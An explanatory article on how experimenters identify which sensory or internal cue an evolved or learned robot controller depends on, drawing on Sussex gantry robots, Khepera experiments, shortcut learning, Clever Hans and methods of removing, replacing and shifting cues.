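# How to identify the cue an evolved or learned robot controller relies on

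## What it means for a robot to rely on a cue

A robot controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can write it by hand or let an automatic procedure, either simulated evolution or a learning algorithm, adjust it until the robot scores well on a task. A high score means that the robot acts correctly in the situations the score covers, but it does not identify which signal the behaviour depends on. That signal is sometimes one the designers never considered, and in a new setting it may be missing or misleading.

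In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) describe an early case from the University of Sussex, in which a robot hung from a gantry and used a small camera to approach a piece of white paper 22 cm wide on a dark wall. One evolved controller did this from widely varying starting points and also followed a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the arena. Other controllers depended on visual features besides the paper. From new starting positions, or with the moving cylinder, they tended to head for spots of light reflected on the walls. During evolution, every trial had begun in the same corner with the paper in the same place, and the ceiling lamps lit the walls unevenly, so a bright patch of wall could guide the robot about as well as the paper did.

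Daylight caused similar trouble in the same laboratory. Controllers that evolved by day did poorly at night under artificial light, and those that evolved at night did poorly by day. This did not surprise Harvey and colleagues, because each evaluation took perhaps three minutes, too short for the daylight to change much.

### The evolutionary loop

Such robots get their controllers from a genetic algorithm, which *Artificial Evolution* (Husbands, Harvey and colleagues, 1997) sets out step by step. The algorithm starts with a population of strings of symbols, often random ones, each of which encodes one candidate controller, such as the wiring of a neural network. The program runs the robot with each controller in turn and scores its performance with a formula called the fitness function. It then picks pairs of parents, with better odds for higher scorers (selection), exchanges sections of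 their strings to make offspring (crossover), and changes a few symbols at random (mutation). Once there are enough offspring, they replace the old population and the cycle repeats.

On the Sussex gantry the population was 30, a generation took about an hour and a half, and the best controller was twice as likely to breed as the median one. For the small paper target the fitness function was

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{20} (-d_i)$$

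where $d_i$ is the distance from the robot to the centre of the paper at the $i$-th of 20 moments in a trial of about 25 seconds. Each controller ran four trials, starting in a different orientation each time, and its worst score counted. The formula contains distance and nothing else. Paper, brightness and camera do not appear in it, so any signal that brings the robot to the right spot earns the same credit as the intended one.

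Reinforcement learning uses more frequent feedback. The designers attach rewards to particular events or states, and the algorithm adjusts the controller (there called a policy) so that actions which led to reward become more likely. Floreano and Mondada stress in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots* that evolution can work from something as sparse as whether the robot reached a target, whereas in reinforcement learning the experimenter typically decides beforehand which sensor patterns or places count as good. Imitation learning uses no reward. It trains the policy on recorded demonstrations, often of a person steering the robot, to give the demonstrator's action for the same sensor readings. No trial score, reward or demonstrated action specifies which signal the robot should derive its action from.

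### A network that can accumulate input

A reactive controller has no internal state: its action depends only on the current sensor readings, and nothing inside it records how long something has lasted. Researchers who set a task with an element of time, as Tuci, Trianni and Dorigo, in *Feeling the Flow of Time through Sensory-Motor Coordination*, did with robots circling a lamp, use networks whose activity carries over from one moment to the next. The usual choice in evolutionary robotics, according to *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013), is the continuous-time recurrent neural network. Each neuron $i$ in it obeys

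$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \beta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\tau_i$ its time constant, and $I_i$ the input it gets from a sensor. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\beta_j$ is a bias that shifts the point at which neuron $j$ becomes active, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $\sigma$ converts activation into a firing rate between 0 and 1. The scaled activations of some neurons drive the motors. Evolution sets the weights, biases and time constants.

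The term $-y_i$ is a leak, which pulls the activation back towards zero, and *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Associative Memory Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly treats each neuron as a leaky integrator. To see it accumulate, take one neuron with no connections and a lamp that supplies an input of 1 from the moment it comes on. A computer can advance the equation in short steps of length $\Delta t$ by the forward Euler method, which *A Signal-Centric Perspective on the Evolution of Symbolic Communication* (2021) gives for these networks:

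$$y(t+\Delta t) = y(t) + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\bigl(I - y(t)\bigr)$$

With a step of 0.1 seconds and a time constant of 0.2 seconds, the activation goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and is practically 1 within a second. This neuron's activation indicates that the lamp is on, but not when it came on. With the same step and a time constant of 10 seconds, the first values are 0.01, 0.0199 and 0.0297, and the activation reaches about 0.40 after 5 seconds and about 0.63 after 10. It grows with the time since the lamp came on, so a downstream neuron that responds once it passes 0.4 will do so at about 5.1 seconds.

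The neuron's activation depends on both the duration and the intensity of the light, so it is not a clock. If the brightness doubles, so that the input is 2, the neuron passes 0.4 after only 2.3 seconds. If the lamp had the same brightness throughout evolution, nobody could tell from the robot's timing whether duration or intensity mattered.

A neuron can respond slowly without a large time constant. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) uses the equation from Beer (1996), with time constants below 3 and weights between −5 and 5. But a neuron can excite itself, which offsets part of the leak. The steepest slope of $\sigma$ is 1/4, so at that point a self-connection of weight $w$ multiplies the leak by $1 - w/4$. With $\tau = 3$ and $w = 3.6$, the neuron behaves near that point as if its time constant were 30. The lecture notes *Neural integrators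 and neural oscillators* (2018) vary the leak directly. The response follows the input when the leak is at full strength, and the activity persists when the leak is zero. A network's time constants are therefore a poor guide to how long its past affects it.

### Cues, shortcuts and reliance

A cue is any signal, sensed or internal, that one could use to predict the right action. The intended cue is the one the designers meant the controller to use, such as the white paper at Sussex. A confounded cue agrees with the intended cue during training but can disagree with it elsewhere, as the bright patches of wall did. A shortcut is a learned strategy that uses a confounded cue and fails when that cue and the intended one disagree. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word in much the same way, for decision rules that do well on data resembling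 the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

Reliance needs no reference to anyone's intentions. It is the amount by which behaviour changes when one cue changes and all others stay fixed. Write the controller as a function $\pi$ that gives an action from two cues, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the internal state $h$. Its reliance on the first cue, in a given situation, is

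$$R_1 = \bigl|\,\pi(c_1', c_2, h) - \pi(c_1, c_2, h)\,\bigr|$$

where $c_1'$ is the new value. An experimenter would average this over many situations, since a controller may use a cue in one place and ignore it in another. Ordinary trials cannot supply the number if the two cues always move together, because they contain no moment at which one changed and the other did not. Somebody has to produce such a moment.

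The comparison can be exact for a single motor command when the network runs on a computer, but not for a whole trial, because a robot that turns differently at the first step gets different sensor readings from then on. Experimenters therefore change one thing in the robot's surroundings and compare entire trials with and without the change.

Floreano and Mondada evolved controllers for Khepera, a wheeled robot 55 mm across. They put a battery charger in one corner of a square arena, marked it with black paint on the floor, and stood a lamp over it. A full battery lasted 50 control steps, or about 15 seconds. The fitness function rewarded turning the wheels fast and staying away from obstacles. It had no term for recharging, but a recharged robot could keep earning points. After about 200 generations, the best robots roamed the arena and returned to the charger with enough energy left for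 two or three steps.

The researchers then moved the lamp to another corner and left the charger where it was. The best controller of generation 240 drove to the lamp and stayed near it until its energy ran out. In a separate test, the charger stayed under the lamp but no longer refilled the battery, and the robot circled on the black area until it stopped. When they switched the light off during the return journey, the robot made wide circles. These tests clearly show that this individual relied on the lamp, but they are little evidence of how often evolution would arrive at the same solution. Whether to call this reliance a shortcut is a separate question, because the designers put the lamp there themselves and steering by it is reasonable as long as nobody moves it.

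A cue can also be described at different levels of detail. In another Sussex experiment, the robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle of the same height and base width. The successful controller took its visual input from two circular patches of the camera image. Roughly, it drove straight when one patch was bright and the other dark, and otherwise turned on the spot. The patches were positioned so that this behaviour made the robot fixate on the triangle's sloping edge. Husbands and colleagues report that the controller still worked when the two shapes were in different positions relative to each other, which rules out a fixed route to one place on the wall. Testing whether the cue is "triangle" or "sloping edge" would require another shape with a sloping edge, such as a trapezium.

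### Why a training score cannot separate cues that agree

Suppose cues A and B have the same value at every moment of every training trial. If one controller computes its action from A and another applies the same rule to B, both give the same commands, so the two robots move identically and receive the same readings throughout each trial. Any fitness function that measures behaviour therefore gives them the same score, and selection cannot favour either controller. More trials of the same kind or more generations would not change this.

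The cues need not agree in every trial. If they disagree in one trial out of a hundred and each controller runs four trials, about 96% of controllers never encounter a disagreement, and any small advantage from using the intended cue must be detected despite noise in the scores.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell images of stars from images of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, as it would have with any of these rules. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location. The usual safeguard in machine learning, a test on examples held back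 at random from the same collection, could not have revealed this, because those examples have the same arrangement.

Something other than the score must then determine which of the tied rules emerges. In the star and moon case, the network's design was partly responsible. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the location shortcut. In evolution, the deciding factor can be how easily random variation produces a solution. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe how Watson and Ficici evolved robots to drive towards a light. Many of the robots reached it by spinning eccentrically rather than steering smoothly. Steering needed a delicate balance of connection weights, while a very large share of the possible weights produced spinning.

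Another case in the same collection concerns an internal cue. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted simulated agents to learn during their lifetimes which items were food and which were poison, so they changed the answer each generation to ensure that agents could not inherit it. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. This worked because the items always alternated between food and poison, so a network could be right every time by reversing its most recent reward, whatever the current item was. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

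### Rats in a maze and a horse that could count

Psychologists met this difficulty in animals long before. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by fine differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were using the smell of the paints, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about rats. It still shows the right form for a test, because the colours, the intended cue, stayed visible and only the smell no longer distinguished the walls.

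The horse Clever Hans is a more famous case, and Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among the older names for shortcut learning. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. He did so for strangers as well as for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his investigation in 1907, arranged trials in which the questioner did not know the answer. In some of them, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans failed these trials, though the arithmetic was no harder than before. He also failed when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, involuntary movements. People bent forward a little after asking the question, which started the tapping, and straightened when the count was right, which stopped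 it. When Pfungst made these movements on purpose without asking a question, Hans started and stopped tapping in response.

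## Listing the cues a task offers and scoring each one alone

An experimenter needs to know what a robot's cues are before changing one and holding the others fixed. Oskar Pfungst, for example, could not test whether the horse Clever Hans was watching the questioner until somebody thought that the questioner might be giving the answer away. In a cue audit, the experimenter lists every signal that predicts the right action in the training trials, then estimates how well a controller could score with each signal alone. Because an audit examines the task and not a particular controller, designers can do it before any training, while the arena and starting positions are still easy to change. The audit identifies shortcuts that would score well, but only tests on a finished controller can establish whether it uses one of them.

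### Drawing up the list

A list of cues naturally starts with the robot's sensors. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* lists all the sensor inputs of the Khepera robot that returned to a charger under a lamp: eight distance sensors, a floor-colour sensor, two light sensors on its sides, and a reading of its battery level.

| Signal | What it predicts |
|---|---|
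| Light sensors | The direction of the lamp, and so of the charger, but not the exact distance |
| Floor sensor | Whether the robot is already on the charger |
| Distance sensors | Whether a wall or corner is near (the charger is in one of the four corners) |
| Battery level | How soon the robot has to be back |
| Time since the last recharge | The same as the battery level |

The battery ran down at a constant rate, so the time since the last recharge carried the same information as the battery level. A controller with internal state could therefore have timed its return without using the battery sensor. No sensor measures elapsed time, so an audit that covered only the sensors would miss this cue.

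The starting position is another cue that no sensor measures. If a robot always starts from the same place and faces the same way, one fixed sequence of motor commands will take it to the target, so the right action depends only on the time since the start. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, warn that fitness quickly reaches its maximum in such a set-up but the result may not generalise to other starting positions. The order of events can also be a cue, as it was for the simulated agents whose food and poison always alternated.

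The list should also include other robots, because where they go and what they emit can reveal what they have found, and quirks of the apparatus, such as the uneven lamplight on the walls around the Sussex gantry. A simulator can add further regularities. For example, if its sensors are free of noise, a controller can tell two places apart by a difference in readings too small for a real sensor to detect. Writing down each step of a trial's setup and marking everything that stays the same between trials can help identify such entries.

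### Predicting the right action from one channel

The quickest way to score a cue needs no robot. The auditor collects many moments from training trials, notes the right action at each, and checks how well one channel predicts it. If the channel takes a limited number of values $c$, and $P(c,a)$ is the share of moments at which it has the value $c$ while the right action is $a$, the best possible accuracy is

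$$A = \sum_{c} \max_{a} P(c,a)$$

A cue's score alone is the score of a controller that sees only that cue and always takes the action that is most often right for its current value. For a cue with continuous values, such as a distance reading, the auditor can train a small classifier on some of the trials and measure its accuracy on the rest.

A cue's score can be too low because a robot's movements affect what it senses next. Trianni's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe a task in which a Khepera robot has to find a small cylinder and stay close to it. Its six infrared sensors respond to both the cylinder and the arena walls. The researchers first trained a perceptron, a simple network without internal state, to tell the two apart from single sets of readings. It did so poorly when tested at all combinations of distance and angle. They then evolved the same kind of network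 in a moving robot, using the share of time spent near the cylinder as the fitness function, and it succeeded. The evolved robot turned away from walls but moved back and forth near the cylinder, so the two objects produced different behaviour even though many single sets of readings did not distinguish them.

Floreano and Urzelai report something similar for a Khepera with a gripper that had to collect ping-pong balls. Its front infrared sensors were too coarse to distinguish a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then rotated on the spot, which swept the object past several neighbouring sensors whose combined readings were enough to identify a ball. Anyone who scored only single front-sensor readings would have judged both tasks close to impossible.

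### Training restricted controllers

Another estimate takes more computation but accounts for the robot's movement. The auditor runs the same training procedure, with the same trials and fitness function, on controllers with restricted sensors or internal state. A blind controller has internal state but gets no useful sensor readings, so it can exploit only the starting position and the time since the start. A reactive controller has all the sensors but no internal state. A single-sensor controller has one working channel, while the others stay at a fixed value. The auditor then compares each score with the scores of the unrestricted controller and a robot that moves at random.

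If the blind controller does nearly as well as the unrestricted one, the trials do not require the robot to sense anything, and the designers should vary the starting positions before they go on. A high score for the reactive controller shows only that these particular trials do not require internal state, which is true even of some tasks that seem to call for memory. The unrestricted controller may still use internal state.

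Low scores are harder to interpret, because the missing sensor or internal state may have been necessary, or the algorithm may have failed to find a solution that exists. A restricted controller's score is therefore a lower limit on what its cues allow. It is more credible as an estimate of the best possible score with those cues if several runs from different random starting populations end at about the same level.

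### When the shortcut scores higher

Listing the cues a task offers matters because evolution may not favor the intended one. Suppose a robot drives up to a junction and has to turn left or right. A sign at the junction always shows the correct side, but the robot's camera misreads it in 15% of trials. A lamp, which the robot always sees properly, stands on the correct side in 90% of trials. The sign is the intended cue and the lamp is a confounded one. If fitness is the share of correct turns, a controller that reads the sign scores 0.85 and one that follows the lamp scores 0.90, so selection favors the controller that follows the lamp.

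The best rule for these trials is to follow the lamp and ignore the sign, which is the intended cue, because using both cues does not improve accuracy. If the camera's errors are independent of where the lamp stands, sign and lamp point to different sides in 22% of trials. The lamp is right and the camera misreads the sign in 13.5% of all trials ($0.90 \times 0.15$), while the sign reading is right and the lamp is wrong in 8.5% ($0.85 \times 0.10$). Following the lamp is therefore the better choice when the cues disagree, and it gives the same turn as following the sign when they agree.

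If the lamp is on the correct side in only 80% of trials, the score of a controller that follows the lamp drops to 0.80, while the score of one that reads the sign stays at 0.85, so selection now favors reading the sign. The two scores are equal when the lamp is correct in 85% of trials, which is the camera's accuracy. Designers can therefore favor sign-reading by making the lamp less reliable or the sign easier to read. With a camera that errs in 5% of trials, the lamp would have to be correct in more than 95% of trials for following it to score higher.

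Internal state also changes the result. If the robot looks at the sign three times, with independent errors, and follows the majority reading, it is right in about 94% of trials.

| Strategy | Lamp agrees in 90% | Lamp agrees in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sign once | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Follow the lamp | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Best rule with one look at each | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Majority of three looks at the sign | 0.94 | 0.94 |

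Combining three readings helps only if their errors are independent. A dirty lens, for example, would cause the same error in all three. Evolution would also have to find a network that stores and combines the readings, which is likely to take longer than finding one that turns towards a lamp.

A difference of 0.05 is also small compared with the noise in a short evaluation. If each controller runs ten independent trials, the lamp-follower outscores the sign-reader in about half of all comparisons, loses in about a quarter and ties in the rest. This advantage is steady over many generations but may not decide the outcome of a short run, so an agreement of 80% does not guarantee that the sign-reader wins.

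### Robots that made the same errors as rats

Psychologists often use a rectangular arena to study how animals regain their bearings. A rat learns that food is in one corner, the experimenter disorients it, and it then has to find the corner again. If the arena's shape is the only cue, the correct corner is indistinguishable from the one diagonally opposite, and rats go to both. *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features* tested eleven rats and ten chicks in a uniformly black arena, and neither species significantly preferred the correct corner to its opposite. One well-known explanation is that animals have a "geometric module", a separate mental system that represents the shape of their surroundings.

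Other cues could also explain the corner errors, and *The Developmental Trajectories of Children's Reorientation to Global and Local Properties* lists two. An animal might remember only that the food was at the left end of a long wall, or it might store a view from the goal and move to reduce the mismatch between that view and its current one. Either strategy would lead it to the same two corners without any knowledge of the overall shape. The same paper cites evidence that human children and adults do not use the single-wall strategy.

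Henrik Lund and Orazio Miglino added a candidate that needs even less. They explain in *Evolving and breeding robots* (1998) that evolving controllers for physical robots let researchers study hypotheses about animals with exactly the set-ups of the animal experiments. Michael Dawson's textbook section *Reorientation without Representation*, on LibreTexts, describes their Khepera controller as a set of weighted connections from proximity detectors to motors. The fitness function measured only how close the robot was to the goal. After 30 generations, in test trials from eight starting locations, the robot reached the correct corner 41% of the time and the opposite corner another 41%. Together these make 82%, compared with the 50% expected if the robot chose corners at random.

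When no wall was within range, the robot drove in a gentle curve to the left. From each of the eight starting locations, this curve took it to a long wall. It then turned left and followed the wall until it stopped in a corner, which was always either the correct one or its opposite. The cues were the wall within sensor range, the set of starting locations and the size of the arena, but the robot had to sense only the wall. According to LibreTexts, performance suffered if the arena was even slightly different in size. Stefano Nolfi later evolved robots for 500 generations in arenas of several sizes and obtained controllers that worked in all of them, again without a representation of shape.

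Floreano and Urzelai describe the original robots as likely to reach the target wherever they started. The mechanism gives reason to doubt this, because a robot that curves left and meets a long wall from eight chosen places could well meet a short wall from a ninth. An auditor would want scores from new starting locations before accepting the claim.

Lund and Miglino's robot serves as a restricted-controller baseline for the rat experiments. It has no map or memory of the arena, yet it produces the pattern of choices that the geometric module was meant to explain, so this pattern alone is weak evidence for the module. Floreano and Urzelai add that it would be wrong to conclude that rats use the robot's mechanism. Such a baseline need not be evolved. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson wrote one by hand in 2010 for antiSLAM, a LEGO robot with reflexes for driving, escaping from corners, staying close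 to a wall on its right and approaching bright light. Without local features to guide it, the robot made the same diagonal errors.

### Light that showed where the food was

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), the robots themselves produced the cue. Groups of ten simulated robots searched for food in a 3 by 3 metre arena. A food source and a poison source, near opposite corners, both emitted red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the coloured paper underneath. It earned a point for each time unit near the food and lost a point for each time unit near the poison. Every robot also had a ring of blue lights and a camera that could detect the other robots' blue lights. The researchers ran 500 generations of selection in 20 independent populations.

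In one experiment, evolution had no control over the blue light. Each robot switched it on with a probability of 0.5 at every time unit, whatever it was doing. The light still indicated where the food was, because robots that had found food stayed there and more of the flashes came from that part of the arena. In every generation after the second, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9, robots were significantly attracted to it. An auditor looking only at the emission rule would wrongly cross blue light off the list of cues, because the rule does not depend on the robot's position.

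Mitri and colleagues measured how much the light revealed with a score for this one channel. At each time step until a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quadrants of its camera image from most to least blue light. They then calculated $p_q$, the share of time steps at which the food was in the quadrant of rank $q$. The information index is

$$I = \frac{H_{max} - H}{H_{max}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q, \qquad H_{max} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

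$H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the food is in each of the four ranks equally often, $H$ is at its maximum and $I$ is 0. If the food is always in the brightest quadrant, $I$ is 1. $I$ is also 1 if the food is always in the darkest quadrant, because a cue that reliably points the wrong way is just as useful to a controller that learns to reverse it.

In a companion experiment, the robots' genes also determined when they emitted light, and the index peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. Even an index this low can reflect a useful cue. For example, the index is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. A robot that headed for the brightest quadrant would then be right about twice as often as by chance.

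Only eight robots fitted around the food, so attracting others put a robot at a disadvantage. Selection favoured robots that did not emit light near it, and the index fell steeply between generations 16 and 46. It did not reach zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light up to generation 500. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less. A robot that still emitted light near food therefore lost less by doing so.

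When the mutation and crossover rates were a hundred times lower from generation 250 onwards, robots emitted blue light near food a third less often, yet the information index did not change significantly. The robots had become better at finding food, so more of them gathered there, which made up for the lower emission rate. The cue's value therefore depended on both the emission rate and how well the robots could already do the task. In the first generation, when they moved at random, an audit would have given blue light a score near zero. Where robots or other learners are part of the surroundings, the auditor has to repeat the scoring as training proceeds.

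### Cues that nobody lists

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is the standard example of a system relying on a cue that no reasonable list would have included. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how he evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone on a reconfigurable chip, where software can change the function and wiring of each cell. The genetic algorithm could use a block of 10 by 10 cells, with no clock signal to synchronize them. It tested every candidate on the physical chip instead of in a simulation, so anything the silicon did could contribute to the score.

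The final circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly. Thompson then held individual cells at a constant value to find out which mattered. Holding some cells constant made the circuit work less well, even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They presumably influenced their neighbours physically, outside the wiring, such as through the shared power supply. The same design also did worse when he loaded it into a different part of the chip. A list of the circuit's inputs would have included only the tone, and not the physical properties of the chip that the circuit also seems to have relied on.

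Floreano and Urzelai argue in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* that evolved systems often depend on aspects of the environment that an outside observer cannot predict. The usual precautions are to add noise during evolution or to evaluate each controller in several environments, but they point out that designers can choose the right noise or environments only if they know in advance what will make the solution fail. This is a little too strong. Evaluating every circuit on several chips would penalise reliance on anything that differs between those chips, whether or not the designer could name it, although the designer would still have to suspect that the chip matters.

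A score too high for the listed cues to explain can show that the list is incomplete. At the junction with the sign and the lamp, no controller that looks once at each can be right in more than 90% of trials in the long run. If one is right in 97% of several thousand trials, it must be getting information from somewhere else, and the auditor should look for the source. A score of 90% does not show whether the list is complete, because an unlisted cue could produce it just as well as the lamp.

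## Testing behaviour by removing, shifting and opposing cues

Once an audit has listed the cues, an experimenter can find out which of them a finished controller relies on by changing one at a time: removing it, replacing it with noise, shifting it by degrees, or setting it against another cue so that the two indicate different actions. These tests are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence. If the robot makes the particular wrong turn that one cue predicts, there are few possible explanations, so this is better evidence of reliance than a failure after the cue is removed, which could have many causes.

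The controller must stay fixed during these tests. If evolution or learning continued, the controller could adapt to the changed conditions, and the results would describe a different controller.

### Removing a cue

An experimenter can easily remove a cue by switching off the lamp, covering the sensor or taking away the target. If the robot then does worse, it may have relied on that cue, but the unfamiliar input may also have disrupted it. Suppose a robot finds its target with distance sensors. With the lamp on, its light sensors add a constant amount to the speed of one wheel, and the network's biases cancel this out. In the dark, the biases have nothing to cancel, so the robot veers to one side and misses the target, although it never steered by the light.

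The Khepera robot's wide circles after its lamp went out are weak evidence on their own that it steered by the light, because sudden darkness might have upset many controllers. It helps to check whether the rest of the behaviour survives. A robot that still avoids walls and drives at its usual speed, but no longer finds the charger, has probably lost a cue to the charger's location. If it also starts hitting walls, the problem is more general.

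An unchanged score after a cue is removed can also mislead, because the controller may have a backup cue. For example, a target might always be in one of two corners, with a lamp above it and a dark stripe on the wall behind it. A robot with neither cue has to guess, and is right half the time.

| Controller | Both cues | No lamp | No stripe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the lamp | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
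| Uses whichever cue is there | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Needs both cues | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The controller in the middle row uses both cues, but removing one at a time would suggest that it uses neither, so the experimenter also has to remove them together. Five cues already give 32 combinations of present and absent, so a practical compromise is to remove each cue alone and then all the cues except one.

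A robot's score can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. The robot may take a longer route or pause before turning, so the experimenter should compare paths and times as well as final scores.

### Replacing a cue with noise

Replacing a sensor's readings with noise keeps the sensor active but makes its readings useless as a guide to action. If the random values stay within the range the sensor gave during training, a drop in performance is less likely to be due to abnormal values. The readings can still change in abnormal ways, for example by jumping from bright to dark within a tenth of a second. Replaying readings from a different trial avoids this, since both the values and the way they change are typical. However, replayed readings don't respond to the robot's movements. If the robot turns its head towards a lamp and the brightness reading doesn't change, it is in a situation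 it never encountered in training.

Noise can also fail to disrupt a controller that depends on the signal. For example, the slow neuron with a time constant of 10 seconds accumulates a lamp's input of 1 and triggers an action when its activation passes 0.4, after about 5.1 seconds. If a new random value between 0 and 2 replaces the lamp's input every 0.1 seconds, the average input is still 1. After 5 seconds the activation averages about 0.40, with a typical deviation of only 0.03, and the neuron usually passes the threshold within a second of the normal time. The action depends entirely on this sensor, but the test barely affects it because a slow neuron averages out the noise. A neuron with a time constant of 0.2 seconds would fluctuate by about 0.33 under the same noise. For controllers with internal state, replaying a trial in which the lamp came on later is a much better test.

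### The Sussex gantry robot

On the Sussex gantry, most of the evidence came from changing the scene while the sensors worked as usual. The robot's camera pointed down at a tilted mirror that turned to face the robot's heading. The camera produced a 64-by-64-pixel image, but the network's only visual inputs came from three circular patches of it, whose sizes and positions evolved together with the network. For each patch, a computer averaged 25 scattered pixels and passed on one brightness value from 0 to 15. A visual cue could therefore affect the network only by changing these three values.

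Harvey and colleagues found that their best controller for approaching the small paper target used only two of its visual patches. When patch 1 was bright, the robot drove straight ahead, whatever patch 2 registered. When both were dark, it turned on the spot. When patch 1 was dark and patch 2 fairly bright, it drove in a circle of medium radius, which helped it follow a moving cylinder smoothly.

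The researchers tested this controller from random starting positions and headings, with the paper in other places, and with smaller or differently shaped targets. It coped with all the changes. Its success from random starting positions rules out a fixed sequence of movements, and its success with the moved paper rules out reliance on a fixed place on the wall. The tests with other shapes show that the robot did not need the exact outline of the paper. But none of these tests shows whether the robot can distinguish the paper from other bright objects. Since brightness in patch 1 was enough to make the robot drive straight, a sufficiently bright reflection in that patch ought to attract it too. Placing a grey target and a bright spot of light on different walls would test this.

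The apparatus provided another possible cue. Two thin vertical bolts held up the lower part of the robot and appeared in the image as dark bars, 2 or 3 pixels wide, whenever the mirror faced them. Harvey and colleagues note that the bars could in principle identify two fixed headings. A controller could have used them as a crude compass, for instance by turning until a bar appeared and then driving at a set angle. This would work only if the paper stayed in the same direction from the robot's starting point, so the best controller's success with moved paper is good evidence that it did not depend on such a compass. Controllers that failed when the paper moved may have relied on the bolts.

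The change between daylight and artificial light was in effect an unplanned substitution test. Controllers evolved under either kind of light could do the task under that light but failed under the other, so the failures cannot be explained by the task being harder at night. Each group must have depended on something about its own lighting. The comparison cannot identify what that was, because overall brightness and the pattern of light on the walls changed together. Harvey and colleagues later shielded the gantry from most daylight and planned to vary the lighting within each trial.

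In the experiment with the white triangle and the rectangle, both 21 cm wide at the base and 29.5 cm high, the shapes differed for the controller mainly in what happened as the robot approached them. The controller drove the robot straight only when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark. From a distance, the edge of the rectangle often produced this combination too, so the robot set off towards it. As the robot came closer, the rectangle brightened both patches, and the robot turned away towards the triangle. The triangle also brightened patch 1 as it grew in the image, but because of its shape, a small turn darkened the patch again and the robot kept nearly the same course.

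The network analysis makes the sloping edge a convincing explanation, but the triangle also had half the white area of the rectangle because the two shapes had the same height and base width. A rectangle with half the area would test whether area mattered, and a series of shapes between triangle and rectangle would show how much slope the controller needed.

### Shifting a cue by degrees

In a graded test, the experimenter changes a cue in small steps and plots the robot's response. If the robot always steers 20 degrees further left when the lamp moves 20 degrees to the left, reliance on the lamp explains this much better than disruption by unfamiliar input. The smallest shifts also stay close to the training conditions, which makes such disruption less likely. A flat curve suggests that the cue has no influence over the range tested while the other cues are in place, but the robot may still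 respond to larger shifts.

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, ran this kind of test on a simulated agent evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. One object falls at a time, and the agent moves left or right along the floor to end up under a circle or far from a diamond. Seven sensors measure the distance to the object along different rays and feed a continuous-time recurrent neural network of 14 neurons, including the sensory ones. The circles were 30 units across, and the diamonds had sides 30 units long. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

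Beer blended the two shapes. If $R_C(\varphi)$ and $R_D(\varphi)$ are the distances from the centre to the edge of the circle and of the diamond in direction $\varphi$, the blended shape is

$$R(\varphi;\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,R_C(\varphi) + \alpha\,R_D(\varphi)$$

so that $\alpha = 0$ gives the circle and $\alpha = 1$ the diamond. The agent had met only these two during evolution. At each step along the series, Beer ran 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The agent caught most objects up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.3 and avoided most of those above it, except for an unexpected rise in catches around 0.85, where the objects looked almost like diamonds.

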